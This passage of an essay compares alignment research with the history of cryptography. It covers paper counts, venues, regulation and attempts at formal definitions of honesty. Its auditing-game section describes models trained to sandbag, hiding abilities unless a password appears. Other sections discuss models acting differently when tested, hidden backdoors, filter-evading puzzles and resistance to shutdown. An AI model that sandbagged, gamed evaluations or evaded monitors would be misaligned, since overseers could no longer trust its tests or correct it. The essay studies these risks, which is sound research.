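In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted safety papers at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. There were 34 in 2020, 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, when they made up 6.4% of all accepted papers. The 2025 count is close to the 1,251 papers that cryptographers posted to their preprint archive in 2018, 36 years after Goldwasser and Micali's first paper. More than four fifths of the safety papers from these six years appeared in 2024 and 2025, so many of their authors are probably new to the subject.

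These figures depend on how the category is defined. Silva had a language model sort 69,290 papers by title and abstract, and a second model agreed with it 85% of the time about which candidates had safety or ethics as a main concern. The category covers misuse and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) as well as alignment in the narrow sense. It leaves out general work on robustness, which an earlier count of overlapping conferences included. Silva mainly wanted to show that safety researchers ignore harm to Black people, but that argument doesn't depend on the growth figures.

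The field looks smaller when measured by people instead of papers. In 2025 roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical research at about 70 organisations and groups devoted to AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. Three quarters of these organisations were founded in 2021 or later. But those 600 people would have had to write two conference papers each in 2025 to account for Silva's total, so much of the work must come from academics and students outside these organisations.

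Companies produce a large share of AI safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 438 papers on safety and reliability from selected universities and 255 (37% of the total) from selected companies between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models. Company employees were prominent in early cryptography too, and most of the committee that founded the IACR worked in industry, but the main definitions came from universities.

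### Forums, conferences and a new journal

Cryptographers who published openly could keep up with their field by following CRYPTO and two theory conferences. Alignment researchers have to follow many more sources. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, acknowledges that it misses a significant part of the field because much research first appears as preprints. It also leaves out discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where some groups of researchers do most of their arguing. Companies publish reports on their own sites too.

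Of the papers Silva counted, 97% appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language processing. Some of these conferences now reserve space for alignment research. AAAI, a large AI conference, ran a separate alignment track for its 2026 meeting, with full papers due on 1 August 2025 and final decisions on 8 November. That process took about three months, whereas Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff spent years trying to publish their work on zero-knowledge proofs.

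The founders of the Alignment Journal think none of these places is the field's home. They say traditional journals are slow and unfamiliar with the alignment literature, machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term performance, workshops filter poorly for quality, and only the most popular forum posts get expert attention. They are describing their competitors, but the complaint about forums is hard to dispute. A forum post can get a devastating reply within hours or no informed reply at all, and a newcomer may not be able to tell whether silence means that experts agree.

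It is less clear that lacking its own venue holds the field back. Cryptography's founding definitions appeared at STOC and FOCS, where most of the audience worked on something else but expected authors to define a problem before solving it. At machine-learning conferences, authors more often show that a method scores well on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. Of the 2,182 papers in her breakdown by topic, only 37 were mainly about agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what goal-seeking systems do, and 113 were mainly about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

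### An auditing game

Alignment researchers have also developed auditing games, which resemble security games. One team plants a fault in some models and another team tries to find it. Taylor, Black and colleagues ran one at the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and the AI company Anthropic (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test, which could lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

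The game ran as follows:

1. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained some to do badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the question. The others were honest decoys, which could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.
2. The rules required a sandbagging model to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when it received the password. This proved that it had the ability and was hiding it. A decoy could score at most 5 points below the model from which the red team had made it.
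3. A blue team of similar size received the models and their test results. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to question the models and study their internal activity. In the second it had another 80 and could also train them.
4. For every model, the blue team stated how likely it was to be sandbagging. To win, it had to give each sandbagger at least 90% and each decoy at most 50%, and a referee had to rate its evidence at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

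The red team won. In the first phase, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other and wrongly accused all three decoys. In the terms used for encryption, its advantage was the share of sandbaggers it accused minus the share of decoys it accused, or 50% − 100% = −50%. In the second phase, it found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Accusing all five would also have got two right, and accusing none would have got three right.

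The most useful finding was that the blue team could restore a sandbagging model's full ability by training it on a single correct answer to a test question. This worked on every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved the decoys too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Developers may therefore be able to remove this kind of sandbagging even if they can't detect it.

This game specifies what each side may do and how the winner is decided, which alignment proposals usually don't. The decoys matter as much as the sandbaggers, because without them a method that flags every model as a sandbagger would look perfect. Simple questioning mostly worked in a practice round, but the red team made only a token effort in that round. The designers of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had made a similar mistake by testing against weak attacks.

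But a security definition covers every adversary within stated limits, and this game had one red team, one blue team and models all built from Meta's Llama 3.3. The blue team's loss is more informative than a win would have been, because one successful attack shows that a method can fail. A win would have shown only that this red team couldn't hide a fault from this blue team. Taylor and colleagues add that a model trained directly to sandbag may differ from one that learns to on its own, and that their password method may have made the hidden abilities easier to recover.

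### Credit for breaking

Conferences publish about as many attacks as defences. Silva's count includes 422 papers mainly about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its faults, compared with 398 on training models to behave well and 124 on safeguards. AI companies also pay bounties to outsiders who get past their safeguards. A young researcher can build a career on breaking systems, as Brickell and Shamir could in the 1980s.

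Attacks in the two fields have different targets, however. Shamir's attack on the knapsack scheme refuted a specific claim that Merkle had backed with his own money. Most attacks on language models show that a particular model will misbehave, which nobody doubted, and its developer can reply that the next version will be better. Attacks on published defences are closer to cryptanalysis because they test a specific claim. Third-party audits also check what a developer says about its own system, but they were the main subject of only 13 papers in six years.

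Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for signs that somebody had tried to prove them wrong. The four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial tests, but none of the six on training from human feedback or on interpretability did. In this small sample, some people proposed methods and others ran attacks, in separate papers, whereas cryptographers such as Simmons and Shamir did both.

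None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. Navaie takes this as evidence that such checks are rare, but a new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. Goldwasser and Micali's paper would have failed the same test in 1982. Navaie also coded the papers alone, was proposing a set of rules to fix the problem, and calculated that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. A better test would take papers several years old and look for later attempts to check them.

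### Paying referees

Referees at machine-learning conferences are as rushed and poorly rewarded as the ones Koblitz and Menezes described in cryptography. They can check whether an alignment experiment was sound, but they usually have no agreed statement of what the method should guarantee, whereas cryptography referees can compare a proof with a stated definition.

The Alignment Journal's founders want to change both the incentives and the standard. They plan to pay referees, probably between $500 and $2,000 per paper. Under one proposed scale, a referee would earn $600 for submitting an ordinary review of a 20-page paper a week early, and could earn $1,500 for submitting an excellent one two weeks early with a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The founders tried a cheaper version on the proceedings of the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, at about $850 per paper. First reports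 arrived promptly, but follow-up replies were slow. The founders acknowledge that payment might also make referees less willing to work for the good of the field.

The Alignment Journal requires authors to make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Its examples are theorems, impossibility results and protocols "with an analyzed guarantee". The editors also ask for counterexamples and refutations of published results, and plan to reject new benchmarks, and attacks that don't engage with theory, without sending them to referees. This is close to what STOC audiences expected in 1982. Most of the papers in Silva's count would probably not meet that standard.

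The journal has seven advisers and eight senior editors, whose fields include reinforcement learning, statistics and theoretical neuroscience. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, so it is too early to know whether good authors will choose it over a famous conference. Donors have paid for its first year. The *Journal of Cryptology* also came after its field's conferences and first definitions.

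### Rules that name a failure but don't test for it

When NIST asked for post-quantum encryption schemes, it specified exactly which game an attacker had to win to break one. No rule on AI defines an alignment failure this precisely.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest. Companies that sign it agree to assess several severe risks, including loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is a recognisable alignment failure, but the code doesn't specify which tests would show that a model is free of it, and companies set their own thresholds for acceptable risk.

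California's 2025 law on the most advanced models also mentions models that evade their developers' control. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire any. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Neither state sets an alignment test that a model must pass.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, test models directly, mostly by agreement with the companies. They concentrate on dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and on whether safeguards hold. Navaie argues that the current standards from NIST, the International Organization for Standardization and the EU deal more with how a company organises its work than with worst-case tests of its models.

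A standard would also need a numerical threshold. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and Bellare and Rogaway's proofs let a bank calculate when to change its keys. Navaie thinks no comparable figure is possible for alignment yet, because nobody has a complete list of the worst failures or data on how often they happen. A regulator could still require a company to win an auditing game against an independent red team, but would have to decide which faults the red team may plant.

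No standards body has held a competition in which designers submit alignment methods and attack each other's. This is probably the least important gap, because competitions contributed little to cryptography's first definitions.

### Courses without a common first chapter

People who want to learn about alignment have more choice than a cryptography student had in 1990. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs online courses in which small groups discuss papers and essays, and ARENA, a London programme, teaches the programming skills needed for experiments. Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) covers subjects from safety engineering to collective action.

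Alignment courses teach different things because they prepare people for different work. A student may learn to find structure inside a neural network, to design a test for dangerous abilities or to compare arguments about future systems. Cryptography students who use Katz and Lindell's textbook, by contrast, begin with a definition of secure encryption that students using Boneh and Shoup's would recognise immediately. Alignment courses resemble Katz's 2002 reading list, which he put together from whatever was available.

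Cryptography textbooks mostly recorded an agreement that already existed. A standard alignment textbook written now would probably do more harm than good, because its author would have to pick a definition before researchers had tested the alternatives. Lecture notes by people working on definitions would be closer to what Goldwasser, Micali and Goldreich did in the 1980s.

### Invited inspectors

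Under Kerckhoffs's principle, any outsider could attack a published cipher. Alignment researchers can do the same with models that anyone can download. Taylor and colleagues used such a model for their game and released the altered versions, so other teams can try their own methods on them. The most capable models usually stay on their developers' computers, and outsiders can study them only through the models' answers or by the developer's invitation.

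The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows why such invitations matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. Nobody could have reconstructed the attack by querying a released model. But METR investigated after the attack, and other researchers can't repeat its analysis without the same records.

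Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside his company, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, the news agency ANI reported that month. If the companies keep these promises, evaluators could see models before release and check claims that outsiders now must take on trust. They would still be a small, selected group, like the five experts who examined the Clipper chip's cipher, and an uninvited researcher such as Blaze might notice what they miss. Embedded evaluators would help more if they could publish their findings without the company's approval.

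Alignment researchers have not had to fight an intelligence agency, as Hellman and Rivest did. The secrecy they face is mostly commercial, and some of it is better justified than the secrecy cryptographers faced, because a thief could do harm with a powerful model but not with a cipher's description. Full publication, the solution cryptographers settled on, may therefore not be available.

### What the customers want

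Alignment researchers have customers, as Bellare and Rogaway did, but the customers usually want something slightly different from alignment. Businesses want models that follow instructions and resist manipulation, and they can judge much of this by using the models. The leading developers' safety frameworks mostly set out what a company will do once a model reaches a certain level of ability in biological or chemical weapons, hacking or escaping control.

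According to Silva, most of these frameworks leave out discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's include it. Companies therefore don't fully agree even on which harms count as safety problems. Researchers haven't followed the frameworks closely either. Over six years, 28 conference papers, or 1.3% of the total, were mainly about dangerous abilities, biological risk, deception by models or methods for controlling untrusted models. Much of this work appears in reports by companies and testing bodies, which Silva didn't examine.

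Still, the frameworks have produced one problem of the kind Bellare and Rogaway liked. A company that promises to add safeguards when a model becomes dangerous needs to know that the model isn't hiding what it can do. Taylor and colleagues based their game on this need. Checking for hidden capabilities is a much narrower goal than alignment, as message authentication is narrower than secure communication, and it may be easier to define for that reason.

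### Too few institutions, or too much growth?

Navaie and the founders of the Alignment Journal hold versions of the view that alignment research lacks the institutions of a mature science. On this view, researchers publish in too many places, seldom check one another's claims, and depend on companies for access to the systems they study. Both propose remedies, which might well improve the quality of the work. Cryptography's history gives less reason to think they would produce shared definitions, because most of cryptography's institutions came after its first definitions or had little to do with them.

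Others worry that people and money came to alignment research too soon. Goldwasser and Micali had no customers waiting, and they could reach most of the people who mattered in a few conversations. A graduate student entering alignment today finds well-funded programmes, established types of paper and employers who want results on current models. She can publish a new attack or training method within months, while a search for the right definition may produce nothing for years. On this view, more funding makes it harder to do the kind of work that founded cryptography, and an original thinker may get less attention than she would in a smaller field.

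Silva's figures support part of this second argument. Agent foundations and scalable oversight, the two topics closest to a search for definitions, make up only 7% of the papers. But if their share was the same in 2025, they accounted for about 88 papers that year, nearly as many as all open cryptographers published in a year around 1982. Growth has not obviously reduced the amount of such work, but it may have made good work harder to find among 1,200 other papers. A selective journal could help with that. The early cryptographers' small community was productive because its members shared a training in how to state a problem, and neither more institutions nor fewer researchers would supply that.

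| Condition | In cryptography | In alignment research, October 2026 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small community | A few dozen researchers in 1982 | More than 1,200 conference papers in 2025 | Absent |
| Common venues | STOC, FOCS and CRYPTO | General conferences, forums, preprints and a new journal | Partial |
| Prestige for breaking | Strong, with attacks on specific claims | Many attacks on models, few audits of developers' claims | Partial |
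| Shared way of writing and checking proofs | Definitions and reductions, often poorly checked | Mostly benchmark results, with no common definition to check against | Absent |
| Open access to what researchers study | Published algorithms | Downloadable models, but only invited access to the most capable | Partial |
| Conflict with intelligence agencies | Strong in the 1970s and 1990s | Commercial secrecy instead | Absent |
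| Demand from deployed systems | Weak at first, strong from the 1990s | Strong for useful models and tests of dangerous abilities, weaker for alignment guarantees | Partial |
| Public competitions and standards | From 1997, using existing definitions | Rules that name loss of control without a test, and small auditing games | Partial for standards, absent for competitions |
| Textbooks and courses | Lecture notes first, textbooks much later | Many courses, no common formal definition | Partial |

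## Does alignment have a goal, an adversary and a formal language that can be written down?

"This model answers honestly" is a much narrower claim than "this model is aligned", and most people think they know what it means. To turn the honesty claim into a security definition, somebody has to state what the model does, what an adversary may do, and when the adversary wins.

### The parts that are easy to fill in

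*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) provides most of the first two parts. It describes an AI system as two procedures. LEARN turns data into a model, usually over several rounds. INFER takes the model, a prompt and some context, such as the developer's instructions or an email the system has opened, and returns a result.

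The adversary chooses the prompt. Depending on the claim, it may also have some of these powers:

- looking at the model's internal numbers
- changing the training data in particular rounds
- adding text to the context
- questioning the model as often as it likes before it attacks

Villa and colleagues compare the adversary's success rate with the model's ordinary failure rate. If a model gives bad answers 5% of the time when nobody attacks it and 30% of the time under attack, the adversary's advantage is 25 percentage points. A model that always gives bad answers leaves the adversary no advantage, so designers also have to prove that the model works when nobody attacks it.

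The adversary wins if the result fails a test called φ, which takes the prompt, context and result and checks whether the result was correct, useful and harmless. Villa and colleagues state that nobody can write φ as a program. For example, if you ask an assistant when your next meeting is and it replies "the one after your current meeting", the answer is correct but useless, and only a person can tell. Villa and colleagues leave the choice of φ to whoever sets the system's objectives, which without regulation is the developer. A model that says elephants can fly therefore passes the test if the developer wants it to say so.

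### Three attempts at a winning condition

Even a perfect φ of this kind could not define honesty. Suppose two models say that Jevons's number, 8,616,460,799, is prime. One miscalculated, and the other found the factors and hid them. The prompt, context and result are identical, so φ must have the same value for both, although only the second model was dishonest.

In the simplest version of the game, the adversary wins if it gets a false answer. For Jevons's number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying 89,681 by 96,079. But this game tests accuracy, and nobody can judge who won when the truth is unknown, which is when people most need an honest answer.

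Another version is based on the game with "yes" and "no". The adversary chooses a question and two contexts that differ only in what the asker hopes to hear. The experimenter runs the model many times in each context, and the adversary's advantage is the difference in how often the model says "yes". If the model says that 91 is prime 80% of the time to people who hope it is, and 30% of the time to people who hope it isn't, the advantage is 0.5. The experimenter can measure this without knowing the correct answer, which is that 91 is 7 × 13 and so isn't prime. However, the adversary has an advantage of 0 against a model that tells everyone the same lie or answers "yes" to everything.

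In the version closest to the ordinary meaning of honesty, the adversary wins if the model's answer contradicts what the model believes. Researchers haven't agreed on how to read a belief from a neural network, or on whether the word "belief" applies to one.

| The adversary wins if | Who can judge | Honest model that fails | Dishonest model that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is false | Anyone who can check the fact | One that is mistaken | One that lies only where nobody can check |
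| The answer changes with the asker's hopes | Anyone | One that sincerely takes the asker's hopes as a hint | One that tells everyone the same lie |
| The answer contradicts the model's belief | Nobody yet, except for planted facts | None | None |

In Goldwasser and Micali's game, the experimenter can always judge the answer because he tossed the coin himself. Alignment researchers can imitate this by planting something in a model during training, as Taylor and colleagues did with hidden abilities. A red team could train a model on a fact, use a password to confirm that the model learned it, and then ask about it without the password. The judge could then recognize a false denial. But the result covers only planted facts, and a model may treat facts that weren't planted differently.

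### Human values are not a specification

Goldwasser ran into a larger version of this problem when she first considered using cryptography for alignment. She told Quanta Magazine that she had looked the word up on Wikipedia and found "aligning with human values" (*Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, 2025). "I don't even know what that means," she said, because human values seemed to her a moving target. She and her colleagues turned to a question they could state exactly, and proved that a filter with less computing power than the model it guards will always have holes.

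Official research plans also treat defining the goal as unfinished work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists defining a system's purpose as a research area separate from checking whether the system works as specified.

Goldwasser's own 1982 paper is the best reply to her. The requirement that a ciphertext reveal nothing useful about the message also looked too vague to define, because nobody could list every fact that might be useful to somebody. The paper's definition, semantic security, avoids the need for a list by covering every fact about the message.

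Adam Kalai of OpenAI uses the same device in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025). His method checks the outputs of several models by comparing how likely each model was to produce them. For any set of outputs considered unsafe, the chance that the combined system produces one of them is at most some multiple of the chance for the safer of two models. If the safer model would do so once in a million times and the multiple is ten, the combined system does so at most once in 100,000 times. Because this holds for any set, Kalai doesn't have to define "unsafe". The guarantee gives little protection if both models are unsafe, and the system may refuse to answer when the models have no likely outputs in common.

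This device works only for comparisons. A model can't satisfy every possible judge, because one judge may demand an answer that another forbids, but it can be nearly as safe as another model by every judge's standard. Semantic security is also a comparison, between an adversary who has the ciphertext and one who doesn't. Alignment researchers would still need something trustworthy to compare with, and nothing suitable may exist for systems more capable than any person.

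A narrow definition can also fail to capture what alignment means. To prove limits on AI security, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) defines an aligned system as one that processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones. Taken literally, this definition can count a model as aligned even if it answers every acceptable question with a lie.

### The system may be the adversary

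Villa and colleagues define security as protection against malicious actors "other than the model itself". Many alignment researchers worry most about the excluded case, in which the model is the adversary. *AI safety mindset*, an essay on LessWrong, compares the difficulty of designing a smarter-than-human AI that doesn't become an adversary to that of defending a computer against clever attackers. Cryptographers give honest users a key that the attacker lacks. It is much less clear what developers could keep secret from a model that is more capable than they are and has learned from most of what people have written.

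Cryptographers have handled something similar, though. In an interactive proof, the verifier has no key and much less computing power than the prover, who may be lying. The verifier relies on coin tosses that the prover can't predict. Developers can also copy a model, reset its memory, and ask it the same question in a thousand different contexts, which nobody can do to a human attacker.

But this protection disappears if the model can recognise a test. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who spent two years working on alignment at OpenAI, discusses this problem in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025. He says that any model a reputable company releases will already have said in testing that it wants only to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model may continue to act that way after release, or it may have said so because it knew it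 was being tested, and its answers during testing would be the same in either case.

### Disputed breaks

When Adleman broke a knapsack message at Santa Barbara, nobody could dispute that he had done so. But if a researcher publishes a conversation in which a model appears to lie, its developer can reply that the model was confused, was playing a role, or was reacting to an unnatural test. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes experimental work on alignment, which looks much like normal science, from some other kinds that may be especially hard to evaluate.

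Definitions can settle disputes over what counts as a break. Before 1982, telling an encrypted "yes" from an encrypted "no" didn't count as breaking RSA. The game about the asker's hopes could do the same for one kind of dishonesty, because it gives a clear test of whether the two rates of "yes" differ.

This reply is only partly convincing. Before anyone had a definition, Lipton and Rivest could agree that the poker protocol leaked. Researchers who can't agree whether a particular model was dishonest have less to build on. They do agree about many simpler failures, such as a model revealing information its developer told it to withhold, so those may be easier places to start.

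### Hardness that helps the wrong side

Alignment researchers have no counterpart to the assumption that one-way functions exist. They would need a problem that even a very capable model can't solve, and a proof that the model would have to solve it to deceive people.

Several of the known hardness results help whoever wants to hide something. Goldwasser's filter fails because an attacker can put a forbidden request inside a puzzle that the model can solve and the filter can't. In 2022 she and others argued that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient inspection will find, though Aaronson notes that other researchers have since found technical problems with their paper. Hardness can hide a model's bad behaviour from an inspector much as it protects a message from a wiretapper. But Gluch, in *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?*, uses cryptographic assumptions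 to work out what is possible in AI safety as well as what isn't.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has proposed a conjecture that might one day serve as a shared assumption. In a small example, a neural network takes 20 bits and produces ten numbers, and its output counts as a catastrophe if all ten are negative. In a random network, each number is negative about half the time, so you would expect a catastrophe on about one input in 1,024, or about 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. A network with none would be an enormous coincidence unless something in its structure explained it. Christiano conjectures that whenever a network has none, a computer can quickly check some evidence that shows, with 99% confidence, that the network isn't just a random one.

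Aaronson is sceptical, because he thinks a network could avoid catastrophes for reasons too obscure for anyone to write down. He and his student John Dunbar have worked out for which kinds of network the question makes sense, since in some common designs random networks give almost the same output for every input. But the conjecture is precise enough to be true or false, unlike most claims about alignment, and either answer would show something about how much people can learn by looking inside a model.

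### Three candidate languages

The UK AI Security Institute set up a £15 million fund, the Alignment Project, partly to bring in theorists who had not worked on AI safety before. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, the institute's chief scientist, Irving (2025), named complexity theory and learning theory among the subjects he wanted.

Complexity theorists have described how a weak, honest party can question a powerful, dishonest one. A theorem about interactive proofs shows that a verifier with little computing power can check an all-powerful prover's claims about any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. OpenAI's alignment team recruited Aaronson in 2022 partly to find out whether such theorems could support "debate", in which AI systems argue and a person judges. He points out that the theorems apply only to claims already stated mathematically.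 He suggests that stating "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" in mathematics may be 90% of the problem.

**Learning theory** explains when a rule learned from examples will work on new cases. Suppose a program chooses one of 1,000 rules because it fits 1,000 random examples perfectly. A rule that is wrong more than 1% of the time has at most a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of fitting them all, or about one in 23,000. The chance that any of the 1,000 rules is that bad and still fits is therefore below 5%. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the program works internally, but it holds only if the new cases resemble the examples. Aaronson argues that alignment is largely about cases that don't, since a model may encounter situations after release that never came up in testing. Existing theorems guarantee very little in those situations.

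**Agent foundations** starts from systems that have goals. Suppose a machine can either switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes in random order, staying on is better three times out of four. Alex Turner and colleagues have proved much more general theorems of this kind. Researchers can use this language to define what it means for a machine to resist being switched off, which is hard to express in the other two languages. But developers don't pick goals at random, and nobody knows how to find a goal inside a trained network, or whether such a network has a goal in this sense. The game about beliefs stalled for a similar reason.

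### Should alignment expect a paradigm?

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, told Quanta Magazine (2023) that the security of machine learning reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people had begun to build working systems but had no comprehensive theory.

Irving is less sure that alignment is the same kind of problem. Lau's *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, based on a talk Irving gave in October 2025, describes two extreme possibilities. In "Adversaria", capable systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a method has to survive the worst case. In "Basinland", training that starts close enough to good behaviour tends to move a model the rest of the way, and engineers can combine several imperfect methods. A security definition suits Adversaria, but in Basinland it might rule out methods that would have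 worked well enough.

Lau took the idea from Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds, including one where cryptography is impossible and one where strangers can agree on a secret key in public. Exact mathematical statements separate Impagliazzo's worlds. Lau admits that the questions separating Adversaria from Basinland may not yet be precise enough for an answer to any one of them to settle which world we live in.

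Aaronson's experience also suggests that alignment may develop more like an experimental science. In *Reform AI Alignment* (2023), he argued that a science needs either data or a clear mathematical theory so that people can find out when they are wrong, and that alignment had lacked both until very recently. By 2025 he thought the field had made amazing progress, but almost all of it by trying things and seeing what worked. He worries that methods found this way will fail on a system much more capable than the ones people tested.

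Alignment research can also be compared to geology and evolutionary biology. Geologists can't rerun the history of a mountain range, so they explain it from the traces it left. Repeating a large model's training is expensive, so researchers may also have to explain its behaviour from its training records and internal structure. Such fields can agree on methods and many facts without one central definition. The comparison is weaker for small models, which researchers can train hundreds of times.

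Alignment researchers could also define narrow goals one at a time, as cryptographers did, starting with whether a system answers different people consistently or has no hidden abilities. But a system that met all of these goals might still not be aligned. Villa and colleagues have proved that one way of combining two requirements works. One system proposes answers that meet the first requirement, and another rejects any that fail the second. If each does its job, even under attack, the combined system meets both requirements. But the second system has to recognise bad answers, and Villa and colleagues think it may need to be about as complex as the system it checks.

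## How long might agreement on alignment definitions take?

Cryptographers defined their goals one at a time, and some goals took almost five times as long as others. The table gives the dates for four of these goals and for differential privacy. "Variants related" means that researchers had worked out which rival versions of a definition imply which others.

| Goal | Problem posed | First accepted definition | Variants related | Standard requires it | Years, posed to defined | Years, posed to required |
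|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | 1976 | 1982 | 1998 | 2016 | 6 | 40 |
| Signatures | 1976 | 1984 | 1984 | 2016 | 8 | 40 |
| Key exchange | 1978 | 1993 | Not settled | None in common | 15 | – |
| Authenticated encryption | 1976 | 2000 | 2000–2006 | 2018 | 24 | 42 |
| Differential privacy | 1977 | 2006 | Not settled | 2020 | 29 | 43 |

### Where the dates come from

Diffie and Hellman posed three of these problems in November 1976. They called public-key encryption "still largely open" and asked for digital signatures. They also explained that an encrypted message needs protection against tampering, because someone who can't read the instruction "erase file 7" might still be able to change it to "erase file 8". Their remedy was to add the date and time to the message and encrypt both with a cipher that turns any small change in the ciphertext into a large change in the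 decrypted text. Nobody defined exactly what such a remedy had to achieve until 2000.

Needham and Schroeder posed the key exchange problem in 1978. Bellare and Rogaway defined the two-party version in 1993 and the version with a central server in 1995. For differential privacy, the starting point is 1977, when the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that published statistics should reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without those statistics.

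The wait for a first definition therefore ranged from 6 to 29 years, with a median of 15. Including shared-key encryption would extend the range to 48 years, since Shannon described practical secrecy in 1949 and the definition for shared keys came in 1997. The table omits goals that people tried to define and gave up on, so its intervals are probably too short as a guide to a new problem.

The figures in the last column are similar mostly by accident, because all five counts start within two years of one another and the requirements all date from 2016 to 2020. The requirement dates also depend on what counts as a requirement. The 2016 date for encryption and signatures is the year of NIST's post-quantum call, and the 2018 date for authenticated encryption is the year of TLS 1.3. The 2020 date reflects one agency's decision about the US census, not a general standard.

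A looser test would give an earlier date for encryption. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) mentions SET, a card payment standard whose designers chose a scheme stronger than Goldwasser and Micali's definition requires, because their protocols would have been wrong with a weaker scheme. Counting SET would shorten the 40 years to about 22.

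### From one definition to an agreed one

Competing definitions usually follow the first one. By the mid-1980s public-key encryption had three very different definitions of security, two by Goldwasser and Micali and one by Yao. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) compared them, and Sloan, Micali and Rackoff showed that suitable versions were equivalent. All three definitions assumed an eavesdropper who can't get any ciphertext decrypted.

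By 1998 cryptographers also had definitions for stronger attackers and for a second goal, non-malleability. A scheme is non-malleable if nobody can turn a ciphertext into a different one whose message is related to the original message, such as a number that is one higher. An attacker who changes an encrypted payment without reading it breaks non-malleability but not secrecy. Bellare and colleagues combined the two goals with three kinds of attack, which gave six definitions, and asked whether each one implied each of the others.

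Six definitions make 30 ordered pairs, and it follows from Bellare and colleagues' results that the first definition implies the second in half of them. Security against the strongest chosen-ciphertext attack implied all the other definitions, so they suggested that "chosen-ciphertext attack" should always mean this version. The result gave researchers a reason other than taste to choose one definition.

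Signatures needed less of this work because Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest set out the possible attacks and the possible meanings of "breaking" a scheme in the same paper as their definition. But they had to overcome the suspicion, raised by Rabin's scheme, that a proof tying forgery to factoring always gives attackers a way to break the scheme. The journal version, *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (1988), still called the result somewhat surprising.

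The definition of secure key exchange never settled in this way. Bellare and Rogaway's 1993 definition paired conversations by comparing their records, but in 1995 they switched to a more abstract rule that Rogaway says he regretted almost immediately. In later work they gave each conversation an explicit label. Other researchers kept proposing and comparing models for at least another decade. Differential privacy also has several variants in use.

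### When did alignment's clock start?

Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Hardly anyone worked on the problem for decades after that, so three later dates are easier to defend as starting points.

In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length treatment of how to give an advanced AI good goals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, restated parts of the subject as five problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on. A stricter reader might say that nobody has yet posed alignment as precisely as Diffie and Hellman posed public-key encryption, and count the years only from when a narrow goal gets explicit rules. For hidden abilities, the count could start with the 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues.

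The choice of starting year matters a good deal, partly because it can rule out some of the quicker precedents. Counting from 2016, alignment has already gone ten years without an accepted definition, longer than encryption (six years) or signatures (eight) took. The next table leaves out the intervals that alignment has already exceeded and adds the rest to each starting year. The dates are arithmetic on five cases, and nobody has offered them as a forecast.

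| Clock starts | Years gone by 2026 | Cases that took longer | First accepted definition | Required by a standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 25 | 1 of 5 | 2030 | 2041–2044 |
| 2016 | 10 | 3 of 5 | 2031–2045 | 2056–2059 |
| 2025 | 1 | 5 of 5 | 2031–2054 | 2065–2068 |

The 2001 row uses only differential privacy, so it is best read as a sign that alignment is already slow by cryptography's standards, if the count really starts then. The 2025 row covers one narrow goal, "no hidden abilities", and the time to agreement would have to be counted separately for each further goal.

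### More people and more money

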